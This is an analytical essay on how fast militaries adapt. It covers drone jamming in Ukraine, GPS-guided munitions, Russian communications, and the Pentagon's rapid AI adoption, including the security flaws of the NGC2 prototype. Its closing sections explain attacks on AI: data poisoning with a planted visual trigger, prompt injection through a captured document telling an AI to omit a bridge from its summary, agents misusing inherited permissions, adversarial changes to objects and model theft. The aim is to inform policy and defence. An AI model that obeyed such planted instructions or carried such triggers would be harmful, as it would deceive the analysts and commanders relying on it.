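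The adaptation cycle is the time one side needs to notice an enemy change and field a response. If the cycle is short, a security flaw in the first version of a drone may matter little, because a better version will soon replace it. Ukraine's short cycles make it the most favorable recent case for the thesis that speed is a form of security, but even there, some users died because their equipment was insecure.

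### How a small attack drone works

The typical small attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which has four propellers, carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and destroys itself on the target. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another sends live video from its front camera to the pilot's goggles. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian drone team. His drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot steered by the video, local knowledge and a navigator's spoken directions. Their radio signals were analog and unencrypted, and as many as a dozen teams competed for a few frequencies.

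A jammer transmits on the drone's frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the original signal. Some drones are programmed to then turn back toward the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off, which keeps the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. His unit also spoofs drones by sending false commands that they accept as their pilot's. For a time it could order drones to reconnect to their operator. They dropped the old link, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground.

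Anyone with a suitable receiver can watch unencrypted video, as militants in Iraq did with video from Predator drones. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* calls video transmission an acute vulnerability for both sides. When a link is jammed, pilots notice and work on a countermeasure can start within minutes, but that work may never start if the video is intercepted, because pilots don't notice interception.

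### New frequencies, cable and onboard guidance

The cheapest way to counter jamming is to change frequency. In frequency hopping, the drone and its controller switch together through a sequence of channels, so the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. According to GIS Reports, this method has kept Ukrainian control links working. The video link is harder to protect, and Jajcay wrote in mid-2025 that digital transmission and hopping were still rare on FPV drones.

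Operators can also control a drone without radio, through a trailing fiber-optic cable thinner than fishing line. Russia first used such drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian forces crossed into its Kursk region, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). The Ukrainians there depended on a single supply route, which the drones could watch and attack despite Ukrainian jammers. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in the Kursk fighting and withdrew in March 2025. Sutea says the drones helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable.

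By mid-2025 Ukraine was producing its own fiber-optic drones. It approved more than 80 designs within months, and one Ukrainian unit now has a model with a range of about 40 kilometers. Troops on both sides use shotguns, physical barriers, radar and acoustic sensors against these drones, but neither side has a reliable countermeasure. However, the cable snags on obstacles and tangles if the drone circles or doubles back, and several pilots whom Jajcay knew resisted using the drones.

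With onboard guidance, the pilot chooses a target, and sensors and software then hold the drone on it. The drone needs no link to the pilot during the last part of the flight, when jamming and obstacles are most likely to cut it. According to The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a newsletter by the British politician Tom Tugendhat, Ukraine intended half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than 1 percent, though the number delivered may have been smaller. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (June 2026), Horowitz counted greater autonomy among the reasons Ukraine had reversed recent Russian gains.

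### How long an advantage lasts

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Ukraine's former defense minister Zagorodnyuk (2026) describes a phase of the war defined less by territorial gains than by technological competition. Estimates of the pace of this competition vary a good deal. Daniel Patt, a former official of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Congress in March 2024 that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacement. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024) credits this figure to Jack Watling of RUSI, but Defense One (2024) quotes Patt as saying "about three weeks".

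Samuel Bendett of the research institute CNA estimated that the cycle for drones and drone defenses takes between two weeks and three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought it typically took a few months but could take a few weeks.

Larger changes have taken longer to counter. In mid-May 2026 Ukraine shot down or suppressed 1,473 of the 1,567 drones (94 percent) in one Russian attack, by its air force's count. Russia then made greater use of jet-powered drones, which are much harder to intercept. *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported on 6 October that nearly half of these were getting through. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine was stopping 77.4 percent of jet-powered drones by early December, up from 50 to 60 percent in the summer.

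| Innovation | How long the advantage lasted | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon at its best | About 2 weeks | Patt, March 2024 |
| Radio settings | 3 weeks or 3 months | Patt, March 2024 |
| Russian fiber-optic drones | About 10 months, until Ukraine had its own in quantity | Sutea, February 2026 |
| Russian jet-powered drones | Several months, and Ukraine has only partly countered them | Muchitsch, December 2026 |

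### What a secure link would have cost

Ukraine accepted insecure drones because it could make them in large numbers. Seven Ukrainian companies built about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Small drones now cause around 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*.

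Jajcay recorded that his own team's drones hit the target and exploded on 43 percent of sorties, and that enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. A sortie used about $500 of equipment, so each hit cost roughly $1,160. If the jammed drones had succeeded as often as the others, a hit would have cost about $800.

A cable prevents those losses but raises the price of every drone. If P is the price of a radio drone, K the extra cost of the cable and j the share of radio drones lost to jamming, the cable lowers the cost per hit only when

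j > K / (P + K)

This assumes that cable-guided and radio drones hit equally often when nobody is jamming. Jajcay said in 2025 that ten kilometers of cable roughly doubled the price. The Kyiv Independent reported in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while a radio drone could cost as little as $350.

| Cable | Share of radio drones that jamming must bring down before the cable pays |
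|---|---|
| 10 kilometers, 2025 | 50% |
| 50 kilometers, at the old price of about $300 | 46% |
| 50 kilometers, at about $2,500 | 88% |

By this measure, Jajcay's team was right to use the insecure drone. But a drone with a 50-kilometer cable can also reach targets that an ordinary radio drone can't, and the calculation omits sorties canceled because jammers were already working. The team's success rate was only 20 to 30 percent when counting all the missions it had to decline because of jamming, weather or faults.

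Some Ukrainian commanders now find the cable worth its price. In September, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that fiber-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Four months earlier, Kyiv Independent had described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. The Guard may be unusual, or its units may face heavier jamming than Jajcay did.

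Jajcay doubts that FPV drones were worth buying. Most of his team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. He objects to the drones' price and reliability more than their security, and he served in only one sector, but his account is a useful check on the casualty figures.

Ukraine also gained from using a commercial satellite network, Elon Musk's Starlink, instead of waiting for a military one. The analyst Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink was cheap, very fast and almost impossible to jam. Russian forces used it too, until they were almost completely cut off, which Lee called game changing. Russia has no comparable system. Any army that relies on Starlink is vulnerable because a private company controls access to it, even if the army reprograms its terminals.

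### Open radios and infected tablets

Poor security harmed Russian troops much more in the first weeks of the invasion. RUSI's *Russian Comms in Ukraine*, written on 4 March 2022 from open sources and contacts in the country, describes unencrypted long-range military radio traffic, soldiers using mobile phones, and what appeared to be a captured Chinese civilian handset.

Later that month US officials told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian forces had located a Russian general from an intercepted phone call and killed him and his staff, as The National (2022) reported. Several other generals died at the front in those weeks. The retired US general David Petraeus attributed the deaths partly to insecure or patchy communications, according to Fortune (2022). Generals may also have had to go forward because so much else was going wrong, so not every death should be blamed on insecure phones.

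These troops talked in the open because secure systems did not reach them or did not work, not because they had been given an insecure system in a hurry. The same had happened with NESTOR in Vietnam. Russia had begun delivering a modern encrypted radio, the Azart, by 2017, but apparently too few units had it. Its manufacturer and senior officers were under investigation for fraud. Russia also had secure phones, called Era, but they depended on mobile phone masts, many of which Russian strikes had knocked out, according to *Ukraine War*, a magazine article from February 2023.

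The open radios may have weakened Russian jamming. RUSI suggests that jamming units held back partly to avoid cutting off the civilian phones and radios that Russian forces relied on.

Hackers also attacked Ukraine's command software covertly. CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), issued jointly by agencies from five countries, describes malware on Android devices used by the Ukrainian military. The malware periodically searched a device and sent out what it found, including data from military applications. CISA attributes it to Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

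Ukraine's security service said it had blocked Sandworm's attempts to enter the armed forces' combat data exchange system. It believed the Russians had prepared by studying tablets captured on the battlefield, according to SC Magazine. But the malware did extract information, according to the joint report, so the defense seems to have been incomplete. Outsiders do not know what Russia learned. The malware had only low to medium sophistication, and its makers made little effort to hide it. A better-hidden program might have kept sending back data for much longer.

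### Excalibur, a mature shell that stopped hitting

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself with GPS and an inertial unit, which estimates the shell's position from its own movements. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E (2014), judged the Increment 1b version effective and suitable for combat, with 97 percent reliability and accuracy of under ten meters, so it was not a hasty prototype. The reliability figure covers faults and does not account for jamming.

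GPS signals from space are very faint by the time they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out over a cone of sky above it. Patt told Congress that the GPS-guided Excalibur shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and only 6 percent after six weeks. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the hit rate fell from over 50 percent in early 2023 to under 10 percent several months later. According to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells toward the end and observers did not see many of them land, so the exact rate is unclear, but in both accounts it fell sharply. Ukrainian officials said the United States stopped supplying the shell because it failed so often.

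The same jamming made another American weapon, the JDAM guided bomb, less accurate, but it recovered. Ukraine received the bombs in February 2023, and within weeks some were missing by between 20 meters and more than a kilometer. The manufacturer delivered guidance systems more resistant to jamming in May. Russia strengthened its jamming and hit rates reached a low in July, but they were above 60 percent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bomb.

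The comparison suggests that a quick repair protected JDAM more than testing and maturity protected Excalibur. The comparison is imperfect because gunners also disliked Excalibur for taking a long time to program, and some Western shells that did not use GPS lost accuracy too, for reasons that remain unclear.

Some weapons stayed effective without a rapid fix. Britain's Storm Shadow missile is less susceptible to jamming because it has two means of navigation besides GPS, including one that compares the terrain below with a stored map. Nearly 90 percent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped struck their targets. According to the assessments, this is because the bomb's size makes it harder to detect and shoot down, though that does not obviously explain why jamming failed.

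### Updating quickly or arriving first

Suppose that a weapon hits at a high rate h for T weeks, until the enemy finds an answer. It then hits at a low rate l for a further a weeks, until an update restores it and the cycle begins again. Its average hit rate is

(T × h + a × l) / (T + a)

The table uses Patt's figures for Excalibur, treating the fall as sudden, and assumes that each update works as well as the first version.

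| Weeks needed to field an update | Average hit rate | Hits in a year at 100 shots a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | about 2,530 |
| 12 | 27% | about 1,420 |
| 26 | 18% | about 940 |

Fielding the weapon four weeks sooner adds at most 280 hits, while cutting the update time from 12 weeks to 3 adds about 1,100 a year. When countermeasures arrive this quickly, update speed matters more than the date of first fielding.

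Patt has some direct evidence for the same conclusion. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones reached about 50 percent efficiency, while those that had to wait for companies to do it struggled to reach 20 percent. Units with good programmers may also have better pilots, so reprogramming probably does not explain the whole difference. Patt blames much of the American military's slowness on its process for authorizing software, which can take months or years and, in his view, can make security worse.

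The result changes when T is long. Russia's fiber-optic drones kept their advantage for about ten months and helped drive Ukraine out of Kursk in that time. Ukraine later copied the drones, but this did not recover the ground.

Even against fast updates, an enemy has other ways to respond. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that Russia copied Ukrainian drone tactics and set out to find and kill drone pilots and destroy jammers. Ukraine had also made Russia's problem simpler by relying so heavily on drones to make up for shortages of soldiers and other weapons. But over four months Russia recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted as drone operators, a Ukrainian drone specialist told the Kyiv Independent. Older equipment such as chaff, the modern form of Window, also still confuses radars, according to another Kyiv Independent article.

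### Why networks, ciphers and aircraft are different

FPV drones are unusually well suited to rapid updating. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so a flawed batch is gone within weeks and the cost of retrofitting, R in the first section's formula, is close to zero. If jamming brings down a drone, the crew loses about $500 and can usually see what went wrong.

Critics can fairly say that the lesson from Ukraine applies to few other military systems. An air force has to keep a fighter for decades, and a faulty update can kill its crew. Changing a cipher does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. A command network connects thousands of people whose equipment must stay compatible, and an intruder who gets into one tablet may learn about units that have never made a mistake. Any AI that the Pentagon builds into its networks has the same problem.

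Price only partly explains the difference, however. JDAM guidance kits and military radios cost far more than FPV drones, yet engineers in this war have updated both within months. They could do so because jamming was obvious and the whole force did not have to switch to a new version at once. The tablets were cheaper than many guided bombs and just as easy to reprogram, but nobody knew they needed reprogramming until Ukraine found the malware.

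## The American drive to field military AI quickly, 2025 to 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the whole US military to adopt AI. His Department of War memorandum calls for small competing teams that gather feedback "within days not years" and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Ukrainian drone teams take a similar approach, flying their weapons, losing some and changing the rest, often within weeks. But while a drone crew can see its drone fall when it is jammed, much of the Pentagon's AI will run on networks full of secret data, where users may not notice an intruder who leaves everything working.

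### The January memorandum

Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behavior matches what people want from it, and officials also use it for agreement among offices. Neither meaning covers security, since a model that follows its user's wishes in every test may still follow instructions that an enemy manages to slip in.

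The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, must get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not written into law. Hegseth wants officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and Authorizations to Operate, the approvals software needs before it can run on a military network.

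He also started seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to hold a first demonstration. GenAI.mil offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

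The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months and thorough testing takes four months. Units would always be using a model whose tests were unfinished, because they would have moved on to the next one by the time the results arrived. Shorter tests would still catch some problems, and keeping an old model also has risks if the newer one is harder to trick.

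Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deploy, how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. A silent compromise would barely affect use, because staff who don't know that an enemy is reading their planning tool will keep using it, just as German forces kept using Enigma until 1945 while the Allies read their messages.

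### Memorandum 11 and the rules for AI-written code

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers the intelligence agencies. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the order combines faster adoption with protection against foreign theft and manipulation.

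Kane and Chaudhry see this as a continuation of the "adopt now, build the necessary systems later" approach. They say the order named no office responsible for assurance, the work of checking that AI is dependable, and required new models to be deployed within a month. The published text supports neither claim. It gave the Secretary of War, the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint assurance strategy and propose standard test methods. The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's memorandum. But Kane and Chaudhry are right that the order directed no money to assurance, and test methods are of little use without people to run the tests.

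The same order requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon had just been in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on how its Claude model could be used. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This reduces its dependence on any one company, a problem Ukraine still has with Starlink, but also gives evaluators many more models to examine. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and equipment to match.

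The Pentagon's rules for using AI to write software, which took effect on 8 September, are more cautious than the January memorandum. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the rules encourage developers to use AI but treat the code it writes as "unverified input". AI-written code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Developers must also record which models and versions they used, so that if one turns out to produce a particular mistake, they can look for that mistake in other code written with it.

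These rules could become a bottleneck, since AI can write code much faster than people can review it. If managers judge teams mainly by how quickly they deliver, reviewers will be under pressure to approve changes they have barely read.

### Cuts at the testing office

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, independently judges whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. In May 2025, eight months before his AI memorandum, Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop any function the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June, examines the results.

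| Civilian posts at the testing office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| All posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The May total presumably includes posts in two directorates that the reorganization abolished, and each later total includes one unassigned post. The cyber team is almost back to its old size, so the cuts have weakened security testing less than the totals suggest. But staff told GAO they lacked expertise in overseeing electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that has brought down many drones in Ukraine.

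The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some were removed for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. Even so, by GAO's figures, there were nearly four programs for each post, up from about two before the cuts. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the faster route to a prototype or usable weapon, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

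GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a case in which this had happened, which is only mildly reassuring because undocumented shortfalls are hard for auditors to find. If the remaining testers missed a fault that got into 300 fighters and cost $1 million per aircraft to repair, the repairs would use up a year's savings.

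In December 2025 GAO recommended a way to test without slowing programs down so much. Testers would help plan a program from the start and test the weapon in repeated small steps, partly on digital models. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations fully and five in part.

### An AI council that stopped meeting

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. A council of officials from across the department coordinates this work, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The council has met since then but still has no charter, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

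The CDAO division that runs the effort had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. Hegseth's memorandum did not cause the council's lapse, which began a year earlier. The Pentagon has agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

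In the summer of 2025 GAO asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. Four respondents said their offices had not identified the project's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The Air Force complained that companies would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms, and the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon had at least 378 AI projects by February 2026, so these ten cases don't show how common the gaps are.

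The CDAO both promotes AI and oversees the policy for using it safely. Its *Organization* page lists "beating bureaucracy" as one of the two parts of its mission. An office that has to report every month on how fast it deploys AI has less reason to fill posts in a division that might slow it down. But the department argues for Responsible AI on the grounds that people adopt a system sooner if they trust it. The NESTOR voice encryptors in Vietnam illustrate how little an army gains from equipment its troops would rather not use.

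### NGC2, "very high risk" after seven weeks

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army network that combines data from soldiers, sensors, vehicles and weapons, and gives commanders AI tools to sort through it. On 18 July 2025 the Army awarded $99.6 million over 11 months to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Anduril's partners included Microsoft and the data company Palantir. *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (U.S. Army, 2025) reports that soldiers who had tried an experimental version in March found it faster and more complete than what they had.

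Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in September, howitzer crews using the new system fired 26 live missions alongside crews using the old one. Anduril said the crews on the old system struggled with delays while those on the new one fired "digitally in seconds". Before the next test, Anduril's Zach Kramer said, "We're not waiting to create some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

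Anduril's prototype lacked some basic security, whereas Robert Watson-Watt, who also put speed first, had mostly given up performance in his radar. On 5 September, seven weeks after the award, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, described the prototype's flaws in an internal memo. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance. The system kept no record of what users did. It also included applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws still to be assessed.

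Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should therefore treat the system as "very high risk", according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

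When the memo leaked in October, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters (2025) that engineers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on existing software features that the first prototype did not use, and he accused the people behind the story of knowing this.

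These replies are plausible, and early exposure did little obvious harm. Only one division was using the prototype, and it was training on an American range. The Army also found the flaws before it had thousands of sets to repair. But if the fixes took only days or weeks, making them before soldiers used the system would have delayed the program by only about that long. If Luckey is right, the Army gained almost nothing by leaving the security features off. And because the prototype kept no records, no one could be sure that users hadn't misused it in the meantime.

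The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to how Chiulli had raised the problem. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business", he said, and he wanted officials to settle such concerns by talking to the right people. A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but if those involved decide to accept the flaw, the next commander to receive the system may have no way to learn about it.

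### From one division to a corps

In December 2025, Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The 4th Infantry Division was testing the system about once a month. Army evaluators reported good progress after a test in January and February 2026, although the test had not pushed the communications links to their full capacity. They planned to use later tests to review the system's vulnerabilities and how it behaved when communications were disrupted, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

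In June the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the shared data system at the center of NGC2, passing over Lockheed Martin, which had developed a rival version. Palantir remained Anduril's partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In July the division used NGC2 in a large mock battle in the Mojave Desert. By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes several security measures that are relevant to Chiulli's complaints.

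| Complaint in September 2025 | What officials and Anduril said later |
|---|---|
| The Army had not assessed outside applications | Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review |
| Nobody could see what users were doing | Monitoring tools noticed odd behavior in one application and isolated it automatically while staff investigated |
| Any user could open everything | Anduril said in October 2025 that it had already dealt with the memo's concerns |

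The automatic isolation is an improvement because it shortens the time an intruder has before anyone notices. The division's soldiers also got an easier way to log in. An earlier version had required them to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, and soldiers in Vietnam had abandoned similarly cumbersome security measures.

Most of the reported problems at the desert test were with reliability. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the hardware overheated and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The whiteboards were a sensible precaution, because units that can still fight without the network lose less if an enemy takes it down.

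The Army is now fielding the system quickly. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the basic layers in September. The following month, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps, which would fight in the Pacific. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million for applications. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

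GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule for this expansion and no estimate of its lifetime cost, and the Pentagon accepted its advice to produce both. The same flaw in access controls will do much more damage as the network grows. In 2025 it might have let an intruder with one soldier's account see one division's data, but by 2032 a similar flaw could expose data from most of the Army.

### A thousand targets in a day

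The United States relied heavily on AI in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They write that the operational tempo was more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

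These figures all measure tempo. They don't show how many targets the planners identified correctly, or how many of those targets analysts would have found without AI. The accuracy of the targeting is not public, as with Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

Tempo affects how carefully people can check targets. If 20 teams had worked around the clock to review 1,000 targets in a day, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets with AI, which says the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, the same 20 teams would have under six minutes per target. If 2 percent of the targets were wrong, the daily number of wrong targets would rise from 20 to 100, or higher if the shorter reviews increased the error rate.

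Speed can also make strikes more accurate. A mobile launcher may leave within the hour, so a strike based on an old target list can hit an empty field or whoever has moved in since. Without figures on errors, outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger in Iran.

Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too readily to a model that gives fluent recommendations with exact coordinates. They cite a 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now older, and they had to answer from memory, whereas a targeting system can supply a model with current intelligence. The test is better evidence that reliability varies with the task than that Maven's targets were wrong.

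The pace-setting projects' first demonstrations, due by 9 July, should have supplied some of the missing evidence. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Hegseth had not required the demonstrations to be public, so some may have taken place unannounced. Even so, the department has not reported how quickly its most important projects are progressing, although it ranks projects by speed.

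### Whether the hurry pays

Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, told an audience in June that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or roughly the work of 140 full-time staff. Most reports probably take less effort than Michael's example. Drafting reports is still a good use for a new system, because somebody can read the draft before it does any harm.

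For weapons and command networks, supporters make a different argument. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that building all of NGC2 and then taking it apart for security checks "would take forever". The Army therefore scans new software as it adds it. GAO found that the Army collects soldiers' complaints and revises the system in broadly the same way as leading companies. Even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

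Hegseth's larger claim, that military AI is a race, involves the three assumptions that Abiri criticized. The first is that the lead will last. The 30-day rule concerns models that companies have already released to the public, so a rival may be able to use or study the same model on the same day. Any lasting advantage must come from something else, such as training, secret data or new ways of fighting. The January memorandum lists two decades of combat data among America's main advantages. Getting troops to use a model well may take much longer than 30 days.

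The second assumption is that safeguards cause significant delay. NGC2 is evidence against it, if Garciga was right about how quickly engineers fixed the flaws. In the first section's formula, a two-week delay at 10 units a month loses only 5 units. Older weapons are different because testing a single software patch for an aircraft can take months. The delay also depends on staffing, and safeguards will be slow in a department that leaves seven of ten oversight posts empty.

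The third assumption is that the country ends up safer overall. This depends partly on how fast rivals are moving. Neither of the 2026 memorandums names China or gives a figure for how quickly its forces are fielding AI. In his, Hegseth states that the United States is ahead and must build on its lead. Trump states in his that competitors are deploying AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and he directs intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI. Classified files may contain better evidence. The government's public reasons for adopting AI are stronger than its public reasons for skipping a month of testing.

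Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators who do not know when a model fails may stop trusting it and work around it. The two also fear that operators will trust models too much. Both problems can occur in the same army, because soldiers who trust a system too much tend to trust it too little after it fails.

### How an enemy can attack an AI system

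AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they inherit ordinary flaws such as weak passwords. They also have flaws specific to AI, which a thorough check of the code can miss.

An enemy who can add to the examples a model learns from can teach it a mistake, which is called data poisoning. Suppose a program learns to recognize vehicles from a million pictures, and an enemy slips in a few hundred pictures of missile launchers with a white stripe on the roof, labeled as buses. The program may then recognize every launcher except those with a white stripe, which it mistakes for buses. Ordinary tests will not reveal the problem unless they happen to include the stripe. Repairing the model is harder than correcting a line of code. Engineers have to find the bad examples and train the model again, or train it to ignore the stripe and risk leaving other planted mistakes in place.

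Language models have a weakness called prompt injection. They receive their instructions and source material as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An enemy could let American troops capture a document containing a sentence that tells any AI reading it to omit a certain bridge from its summary. An analyst who asks for a summary of 500 captured documents may never see that sentence.

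The danger grows when the model is an agent that can send messages, open files or control other software. An agent usually has the permissions of the person who started it. On the NGC2 prototype of September 2025, where any user could open everything, a hidden instruction could in principle have made an agent collect secrets from the whole division. Limiting each agent to the files it needs will not stop such an attack, but it will reduce what the enemy gains.

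An enemy can also make an image recognition program misclassify an object by changing its surface slightly, in ways a person would not find odd. Like Window, the foil that blinded German radar, this countermeasure can be far cheaper than the system it defeats. An enemy can steal a model by copying its files, or by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to help companies guard against the second method, called distillation.

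Frequent updates can stop some of these attacks, because a trick that works on one model may fail on its replacement, much as a jammer in Ukraine becomes useless when the drones change frequency. But successive models often share much of their training data, so poisoned examples may affect all of them. Each new model can also bring back a problem that testers thought they had eliminated.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

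AI can also help people find flaws in other systems faster. An AI model took about 60 hours to find the attack on the HAWK signature design that two years of expert review had missed. Attackers and defenders can both use such tools, and it is unclear who gains more.

Ross Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs gives a rough way to think about it. The attacker could expect to find one bug, and there was a 99 percent chance that the defender had missed it. Suppose that AI makes both of them k times as productive. The attacker then finds about k bugs, and the defender misses a share of e^(−k/100), where e is about 2.718. The number of bugs that the attacker finds and the defender has missed is therefore about

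k × e^(−k/100)

| How much AI multiplies both sides' testing (k) | Share of bugs the defender misses | Bugs the attacker can use if the defender installs every repair | Bugs the attacker can use if the defender installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 1,000 |

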